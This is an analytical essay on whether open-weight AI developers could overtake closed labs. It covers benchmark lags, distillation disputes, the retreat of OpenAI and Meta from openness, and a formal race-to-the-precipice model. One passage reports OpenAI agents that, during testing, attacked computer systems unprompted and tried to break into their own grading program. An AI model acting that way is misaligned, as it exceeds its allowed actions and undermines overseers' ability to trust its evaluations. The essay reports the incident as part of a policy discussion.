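*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written around June 2026, plotted how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin joked that readers should cash in their pensions, because a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026.

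Dborin then repeated the analysis for 18 separate measures from the same testing company. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. A large part of the improvement in the headline index came from programming, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag had grown moderately. A straight line is also a poor guide here because it would put open models ahead once it passed zero, and the method doesn't explain how they would overtake.

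For a few weeks the forecast looked better than its author expected. When Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro in October, the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Willison reported that this put it above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, adds that it passed Meta's Muse Wonder. Opus 5.5 had come out in September, so on this index K3.1 Pro was between five and nine weeks behind when its weights appeared.

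Then the closed developers moved ahead again. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index from time to time, which may account for some of the difference. Raschka measured the 93-day lag on the day of the forecast but used the Progress Index, so it is not an exact test of Dborin's forecast. But the 11-point gap on the Intelligence Index, which Dborin used, also rules out a lag of zero.

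### How a poorer developer keeps up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If money were the only difference, a developer with a tenth of the budget would be one year behind if costs fell tenfold a year, and about two years behind if they fell threefold a year. Most measured lags are shorter, so followers must have some help that this calculation leaves out.

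Epoch describes three ways a poorer developer can get more from its computers. It can invent better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Only the first can put it ahead, but the other two narrow the gap, which would make it easier to overtake the leader later.

Copying works because it is easier to do something once someone has shown it can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1-preview, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. But even a developer that understood a new model the day it came out would have to train its own. Epoch assumes this takes three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

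Distillation gives a follower more specific help. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers and the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes little data by AI standards. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude. That many tokens would cost $5 million at the $50 per million that Anthropic charged for Fable in July 2026.

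Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several times over, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. The student model also tends to perform worse than its teacher. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, the largest of which scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. Some of that gap comes from the students' smaller size, but even a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would only match it. To surpass the teacher, the student has to learn by trial and error, as the teacher did, and Epoch expects poorer developers to need their own computers and practice tasks for that.

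### The accusations against Moonshot

The extent of open developers' reliance on distillation is disputed. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in early 2026. In July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

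Moonshot had at most 37 days to train K3 on Fable 5's answers, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to use the answers in the last stages of training, but hardly long enough to build a model of K3's size from them. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

K3's uneven abilities are another clue. UK AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this fits the accusations. A closed model with good safeguards refuses many requests about hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about the subject. However, K3 would show much the same weakness if Moonshot had focused on other skills.

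Closed developers then made distillation harder. Chinese companies released little of note for two months, and some observers concluded that open models had depended on distillation all along, according to DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which came closer to the frontier than K3 had. According to 问舟, Moonshot made it by giving K3 a large amount of further trial-and-error training in hundreds of fields. This is some evidence that open developers can improve without fresh answers from closed models, but it's not conclusive, since Moonshot may have kept older answers or found a way round the defences.

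The dispute matters less than it seems for an open project that wants to be first. If the critics are right, the best open models are close behind because their developers can learn from closed models, and the project would lose that help once it caught up. If Moonshot's defenders are right, at least one open developer can make a good part of the progress itself.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

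All these lags are measured from the day a closed model becomes available, but its developer has had it longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be about 114 days before it released Fable 5. Developers use part of this time for safety tests.

To compare what two developers can actually build, the calculation has to include both delays:

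*lag between finished models = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay*

Amazon's Ergo reached the level of Fable 5 with a public lag of 175 days. If Anthropic had a model that good 114 days before it released Fable 5, and Amazon published Ergo after 30 days of preparation (an invented figure), the lag between the finished models was 259 days, or about eight and a half months. The public lag would match the lag between finished models only if both developers waited equally long before release. A developer that gives its weights away might also wait a long time, because it can't withdraw them if a later test finds a fault.

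Epoch says its index may understate the gap, partly because leading companies hold some models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A company could also offer its best model only to selected customers. A follower would then have no outputs to distil and might not know what to imitate, so the most advanced models could become the hardest to catch up with.

### If AI does the research

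The leader would be more likely to extend its lead if it could use its best AI to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from doing this were so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. It thinks the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same, but it offers no measurements to support this.

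Suppose a closed developer is four months ahead of an open one when it builds an AI that doubles the speed of research. The open developer takes four months to build an equally good AI. In that time the closed developer does eight months' worth of ordinary research, so its lead in ability doubles. The open developer then also works at double speed, and covers those eight months' worth of research in four. It is still four months behind, but during those four months its system is much worse than the closed developer's.

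That would weaken the incentive argument even if the lag stayed the same, because users would pay more for the larger advantage. The lag would also grow if the leader had more chips to run its AI researchers. If the open developer's research went only one and a half times as fast, it would need five months and ten days to make the same progress.

Followers would have some protection as long as closed developers sold access to their best research AI, since anyone could pay to use it. But a developer that expected to win the race might keep it in-house. An open project could publish its own research AI and benefit from what thousands of outside groups did with it, although its richer rivals could run the same system on more computers.

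### What could put an open model in front

No open model has clearly led on Epoch AI's index. Epoch reports that every model at the index's frontier from 2023 until at least December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

The nearest thing to an exception is an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In July 2024, it scored 128 on the index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, close enough for Epoch AI to call a tie. Cloutier and colleagues explain that closed developers had made little progress beyond GPT-4 in the preceding year because OpenAI was making its models cheaper and faster while it worked on something new. The tie lasted 51 days, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it had been developing in private while closed developers seemed to have stalled.

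A halt in closed progress would give open developers more time. It might come from a technical obstacle, a shortage of money or chips, a new law, or a decision to pause. If open models are four months behind and keep improving at the same speed, they would catch up after four months and then take the lead. Based on the gap in the LessWrong study's private tests, catching up would take eight to ten months. All the leading closed developers would have to stop, since any that continued would lead instead. Open developers would probably also slow down as they approached the frontier, because there would be less left to copy. A technical obstacle would presumably stop them as well.

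An open developer could also overtake by finding a new method first. Poorer developers have reason to gamble on unusual ideas that might save a lot of computing power, while a company that spends billions on a training run has reason to prefer what already works. DeepSeek, for instance, invented GRPO, a way of training models by trial and error that uses less computing power. But the largest advances of recent years, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Rich developers can also test more ideas. And because some methods save more compute in larger training runs, a breakthrough made with few computers may help a rich company most.

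Publication would let closed developers start copying the method at once. If they needed three months to train a new model with it, the open project would lead for about three months, or longer if outsiders found the method hard to reproduce. A lead that short would matter little for an ordinary model, but it could be enough if the published model were an AGI, because the incentive argument doesn't depend on the free system staying the best.

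## Do organisations that set out to lead in the open stay open?

An open project that reached AGI first would still have to publish it. It would have promised to do so years earlier, when it had little worth selling, and would have to keep that promise once its system was enormously valuable. OpenAI and Meta made the best-known promises of this kind, and both now keep their best models closed. The Chinese developers who lead in open weights have a better but shorter record, and some have begun to hold models back.

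### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* records his proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. This resembles the 2012 commenter's hope that the "good guys" would get there before the companies, but Altman had not settled how open the project would be. In another early email, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested that five people should govern the technology and keep discussing which work to open-source.

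OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI was more cautious in its founding legal document, which said it would seek to open-source technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

Three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders were discussing when to become less open. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had sent Musk a link to Scott Alexander's essay against openness and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted much of Alexander's case in a reply that Internal Tech Emails reproduces. He agreed that if AI could suddenly improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help somebody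 unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought OpenAI could keep the science to itself. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

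According to OpenAI's own timeline, its research in early 2017 led it to expect that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power. That July, Sutskever thought the hardware might cost less than $10 billion in total. (OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 alone is five times that.) In a charter published in 2018, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and help it instead. In March 2019 it set up a company whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

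OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019, when it published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the others, along with the training data and code, because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news and spam. It then released the larger versions one at a time. It published the largest in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already made and published their own copy with about $50,000 of computing.

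GPT-3 followed in 2020, and OpenAI never published its weights. It sold access instead and gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few people could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also stopped disclosing the model's size, data and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told the technology site The Verge that competition mattered more at that point, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to be so open in its early years.

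### A free model to discourage rivals

OpenAI considered going back to open weights before GPT-4 came out, for a reason very close to the incentive argument. In an October 2022 email, Altman told its board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or anyone else did. Stability AI was a start-up that had just published a popular image generator. Altman expected the release to discourage others from releasing similar models and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, quoted in Willison (2026), became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

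This is good evidence that the short version of the 2012 argument is plausible, because Altman had spent years funding start-ups and knew how investors think. But he wanted to use the argument for the opposite purpose. The model he proposed to give away was as good as one OpenAI had been selling for two years, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months earlier. A free model at that level would have protected OpenAI's lead, because it would have taken customers from start-ups trying to catch up but few from OpenAI's next product.

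OpenAI was slow to carry out the plan. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August it published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it released GPT-5, a better model, and kept its weights closed.

### What the lawsuit decided

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing Sutskever's 2016 email and saying Musk had understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Musk's company, xAI, also kept Grok 4 closed.

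The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. The main claims were that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and that its leaders had enriched themselves. On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

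Much of the argument was about when the alleged breach had happened. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, explains that Musk dated it to 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, by his account, OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. OpenAI closed over several years and gave a plausible reason at each step, so a donor could easily wait too long to object. Anyone who funds an open project could run into the same difficulty.

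OpenAI's lawyers also argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Altman had proposed the project so that someone would build AGI before Google did. OpenAI kept the goal of winning, which became a reason to give up the non-profit structure that was meant to make winning worthwhile.

### Meta

Meta's promise was more explicit. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its long-term aim was to build general intelligence and open-source it responsibly. He published an essay in July, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that briefly tied with the best closed ones. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes his business reason, that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system that could restrict what it built. He also argued that publishing Llama cost Meta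 no revenue, because its business did not rely on selling access to models. But in an interview that April, he had said that he was not committed to releasing everything, and wouldn't release a model if a change in its abilities made that irresponsible.

A year later Zuckerberg was preparing to build "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). The Llama models had received a middling reception, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and Meta had rebuilt its AI group at great expense.

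The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, since only selected partners could build on it. It led on some tests of answering health questions and combining text with images, but *Life After Llama* reports that it fell short in programming and longer autonomous tasks. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

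Meta partly returned to open weights in 2026. On 10 August it published a small model called Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its best model on the market at the time. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg argued in an essay published that day that no handful of companies should control powerful AI. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that other people discussed (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta is almost certainly the major American laboratory that, according to Mozilla's September report, had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks. The report doesn't name the laboratory.

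By the time Meta kept the promise, it had two better models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Published them |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided at release |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Kept them closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Published them under a restrictive licence |

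Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Lambert (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026) places it behind the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already two and three months old. Muse Wonder was behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the usual tests. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

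The licence also requires any company that earns more than $20 million a month across all its businesses to get a separate agreement with Meta before using the model in a product. The terms cover the model's outputs too, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether developers can train other models on those outputs. He expects many people to ignore the licence, and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. But the largest companies, which spend the most on AI, are the least likely to risk a violation, so a free AGI released on such terms would leave some of the best customers to its rivals.

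### The Chinese developers

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company would not become closed, because building a strong technical community was more important. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. The lasting advantage, in his view, was a team that kept learning. He also said that publishing earned researchers respect and attracted talent, and he called it more a matter of culture than of business.

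DeepSeek has since published the weights of V3, R1 and V4, each its leading model at the time. It could be patient because Liang's investment fund paid for the research. But it has not published its training data. A closed developer also already had a model at least as good when each of these came out, so DeepSeek has never had to decide whether to give away the best model in the world.

Alibaba releases some of its models openly and keeps others closed. It has published the weights of many versions of Qwen, including some large ones, but not those of Qwen3-Max, its flagship of September 2025. In January 2026 it added a closed version of Qwen3-Max that reasons at length, and a month later it published the weights of Qwen3.5, a new and smaller model. The open models bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business, and customers who want the strongest model have to buy access from Alibaba.

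Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, published GLM-5 in February 2026. In March it began selling GLM-5-Turbo, a faster variant for long tasks, without publishing the weights, and said it would apply what it had learned to its next open model. It later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so GLM-5-Turbo looks more like a closed side product than a change of policy.

Other Chinese developers have moved towards openness. The head of the search company Baidu argued in 2024 that open models would fall behind, but Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in 2025 after DeepSeek's success. Moonshot kept its main models closed until it published Kimi K2 in July 2025. However, Lambert notes that other prominent open developers now include revenue limits like Meta's in their licences, so that they can collect a share of what companies earn by hosting their models.

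### Projects that stayed fully open

A few groups have kept publishing everything. EleutherAI began in 2020 as volunteers who met online and wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It is probably the closest thing to the 2012 commenter's plan in the era of large models. In February 2022 it published a model with 20 billion parameters, along with its data and code. The model was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3 and came out about twenty months later, and EleutherAI needed a cloud company to lend it the chips. It then turned mostly to studying how models work and left others to build larger ones.

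The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models since 2024. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, released in November 2025, performed about as well as a Qwen model of the same size released seven months earlier. Training it took roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4. Switzerland's Apertus, which used several times more compute than Olmo 3, was also well behind the leading models.

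These groups are non-profits and public institutions without shareholders, and they never had a model that a company would have paid much for. Their record shows that an organisation can keep publishing for years on grants and donated computers, but it is little evidence of what one would do if it were leading the race.

### Why developers close

OpenAI and Meta have given cost, safety and competition as their reasons for closing. Cost certainly played a part. Zuckerberg told the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta decided to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the new models, and a company that has taken such a risk will want to be able to charge for the result. But DeepSeek and Moonshot also have expensive computers to pay for, and they publish their best models. Developers need income to cover these costs, but some can get it without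 closing.

Safety was probably a real concern for some of the people involved. Sutskever raised it in private when OpenAI had nothing to sell, and the staged release of GPT-2 is consistent with a developer that worried about misuse and then worried less. Concerns about safety explain what happened afterwards much less well. By late 2022 Altman was willing to give away a model as capable as GPT-3 if that would hold back competitors, although others had published models of that size by then, so releasing one more was less dangerous. Meta trained Muse Spark Open further to resist misuse, and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it met the company's safety thresholds. Meta has not published comparable evidence that Muse Wonder would fail them.

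Another explanation is that developers are open while they are behind and stop when they reach the front. A follower gains recruits, reputation and outside help by publishing, and loses few sales because customers prefer the leader anyway. Sutskever's remark about recruitment fits this well, and so do the conversions of Baidu and Moonshot. The French company Mistral also fits. It made its name with open models in 2023, kept its flagship closed in February 2024, when it could present the model as second only to GPT-4, and returned to open flagships in December 2025 after falling well behind. But Meta kept Muse Spark closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, though neither company was in front.

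These cases fit the explanation once we recognise that a model can be worth selling without being the best in the world, as long as it is better than what customers can get for free. Meta's choices in the autumn of 2026 fit this closely. The model it opened was weaker than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. It hadn't decided to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, which was ahead of every Chinese model according to Wang's comparison, reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind did something similar with its protein model AlphaFold. It published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021. Three years later, when a sister company was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, DeepMind at first withheld the code. After scientists protested, it released the code for non-commercial use only.

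Moonshot is the hardest case for this explanation, because it publishes its best models even when they are ahead of every other open model. It may have less to lose than an American company. It ran out of computing capacity for its subscribers in July 2026, and some foreign businesses won't send their data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. By letting others host its models and taking a share, Moonshot can earn money from customers it couldn't serve itself. Those reasons would weaken if it had plenty of chips and a system nobody else could match.

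The European Union's AI Act also encourages openness less at the frontier. It exempts open-source models from some documentation rules, but Constantin points out that the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones.

An open project that reached AGI first would have an unusually strong reason to hold it back, because no free system would be nearly as good. In the earlier example, the only AGI on the market brought in $40 billion in four months. To release its system openly, the project would have to give up that kind of revenue, even though its staff could find serious safety reasons to wait and its backers could point out that the money would pay for the next system. None of the developers that kept publishing has yet had to give up that much money.

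## Would an open contender make the race more careful or less?

An open project can end the race only by winning, and until then it is one more competitor. If a company looks likely to finish first, the project's developers also have a reason to hurry, and may skip the tests they want the company to run. The 2012 commenter conceded this and suggested that the open team could gain time by persuading the company's customers to wait.

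### Asking customers to wait

The commenter imagined a publicity campaign around the time of the company's launch. It would tell customers that the company's AGI was very risky and that a free one was coming soon, after its developers had tested it thoroughly for dangers. The commenter expected many customers to put off buying. Fewer people would then run the risky system, and the open team could hold back its own until it had finished the tests. If the tests revealed terrible dangers, the news might also frighten people away from other untested AGIs. The commenter noted that all of this would take good advertising and public education.

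A customer who waits for the open AGI loses whatever the closed one would have earned in the meantime. Suppose a firm would gain $1,000 a month from the closed AGI, after paying the subscription, and expects the free one in six months, so waiting would cost it $6,000. If it sees a 1% chance that the closed AGI will do $200,000 of damage to its business, its expected loss from that risk is only $2,000, so it buys. The risk of a disaster that harms everyone would deter the firm even less, because its own subscription hardly changes the chance of such a disaster and waiting doesn't protect it if other firms buy. The campaign would therefore work better against ordinary faults than against the catastrophes that the commenter feared.

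In similar cases, buyers haven't waited for a free alternative. Celera's customers paid millions of dollars for genome data that would soon be free, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing after strong open models appeared. Customers who pay by the month can subscribe now and cancel when the free system arrives. News of a free AGI might make customers refuse long contracts, but they would still use a risky commercial system until the free one arrived.

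Some of the danger also comes before there are any customers. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. This happened during testing, so a customer boycott could not have prevented it. A company with an AGI could also use it in-house, or might gain enough power to take control of everybody else, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage. In that case it would hardly matter whether customers were waiting for something better.

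The commenter's hope that frightening discoveries would make people more careful has more support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concludes that AI companies must slow down, partly because of the OpenAI incident and partly because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that learning that a system is unsafe is of little use if nobody can stop its development or release.

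The open team would also have to keep its unfinished system private, because if it published the weights during development, anyone could run the untested version. Until testing was over, the project would work much like a closed developer.

### A model of the race

How much safety would a team give up in order to win? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work this out for a simple race:

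1. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

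Suppose that *µ* is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If five teams all have a safety level of 0.4 and one lowers its level by 0.01, that team's chance of winning rises by 0.005, which is 0.01 divided by *µ*. Winning is worth 0.4 to the team, because its AI works 40% of the time, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.002. But the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case the change adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The gain and the loss cancel out, so no team wants to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

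If there are only two teams, each has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so the expected loss from the same cut is 0.005. The cut can't gain a team more than that, even when its AI is certain to work, so both teams take every precaution. A team in a crowded race is more reckless because it will probably lose, and its carelessness does harm only if it wins.

If everybody knows everybody's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to be reckless enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking. Its level of safety is

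*s = lead in skill ÷ enmity*

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could win by dropping all its precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could still overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would be no better off than if it let the safer team win.

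The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Number of teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everybody knows everybody's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all make this race more dangerous. Under other assumptions in the model, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but the best of many teams is rarely weak.

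The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure skill and safety on these scales. The model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, that they all dislike each other equally, and that the race has a single winner. It is more useful for judging whether an open project would make teams more or less careful.

### What an open project changes

Publishing helps outsiders enter the race, which adds teams. It also shows rivals how far the project has got. Because everyone can start from the same code, it narrows the differences in skill between teams. In the model, no team takes any precautions if those differences almost disappear.

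An open project could also reduce the number of teams if groups merged as the 2012 commenter hoped. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers. In the table, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% when enmity is 1 and every team knows every team's skill. But a merger of small open groups wouldn't do much if none of them had a chance of winning, so the leading companies would have to join.

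The effect on enmity could go either way. Most people would probably rather lose to a project that gives them its AGI than to a company that keeps it. If publication halved both the leader's advantage in skill and the enmity, the leader's level of safety wouldn't change. But a company's shareholders may prefer to lose to another company, because they could still sell a cheaper, slightly worse AGI, whereas a free one might leave them with nothing to sell. The incentive argument requires a free AGI to destroy its rivals' profits, but that gives companies a reason to give up only if they expect to lose. The more certain they are that a free AGI would destroy their profits, the more reason they have to finish first.

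It also matters how careful the open team is. If everyone knew that the runner-up would never compromise on safety, the leader could take full precautions too and still win. So a careful open follower doesn't force anyone else to hurry, but it isn't likely to win either. A team that insists on complete safety can beat a completely reckless one only if it leads by more than 1 in skill, which is half the entire range in this example.

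### Close competition near the finish

Bostrom makes a similar argument about time. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when somebody is about to build very advanced AI.

The leader may find that it needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI, and that it can't start until the rest of the system works. If it is a year ahead, it can do this and still finish first, but if it is only three months ahead, it has to skip the work or lose its lead. Some of its rivals may be just as careful, but a large group will probably include at least one that isn't, and will also find it harder to agree to wait.

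A safety method can make a developer lose its lead even if it doesn't delay development. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower speed for a while, and use the time to find a better method or negotiate with its rivals. If a rival were close behind, the developer would soon have an inferior product.

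A close race might produce several AIs, but Bostrom doubts that they could keep one another in check. One reason is that developers who share code are likely to share its flaws, so their AIs could all fail in the same way. He does see a political advantage in a close race, because it makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself.

Publishing early affects the race less, since rivals would probably have learned the same things by the time they mattered. Bostrom therefore considers a project that starts open and closes near the end, much as OpenAI later did.

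His argument fits an industry limited mainly by code and ideas better than it fits today's, where a developer with little money may know a method but lack the computers to use it. Published weights help followers catch up more than published methods do, because someone else has already paid for the training.

### How long a leader can pause

A leader can pause for about as long as its lead and still be in front when it resumes. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to use some of its lead this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to align the model better with what people want. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

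In early December, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one on general tests, so the six-week delay equaled nearly half of that gap. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and he puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. Chinese developers make most of the best open models, so by his estimate the delay used up 12% to 23% of Anthropic's lead over them.

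Other closed companies are at least as close behind Anthropic as open developers are, so for now the closed companies probably limit how long Anthropic can pause. Open developers would matter more if all the leading companies agreed to stop together. Those companies could then ignore one another, but after three months or somewhat more they would have to worry about an open developer that hadn't signed the agreement.

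*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues. For the same reason, the delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks. It still gives the company six more weeks to improve its security before the next model's weights exist.

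Anthropic also decided to try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland expects that if it kept doing this until AI was very advanced, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of office work by three and a half to five months.

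If the law makes a company wait before using a new model for its own research, an open follower limits how long that wait can be useful. If a comparable open model appears after 93 days, a company that has to wait 90 days can use its own model just before everybody can download something similar. If the wait were six months, the company could do its research with the open model for the last three. A longer wait would work only if the law also covered research done with open models, or if those models were worse at research than their general test scores suggest.

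### Limits that everybody shares

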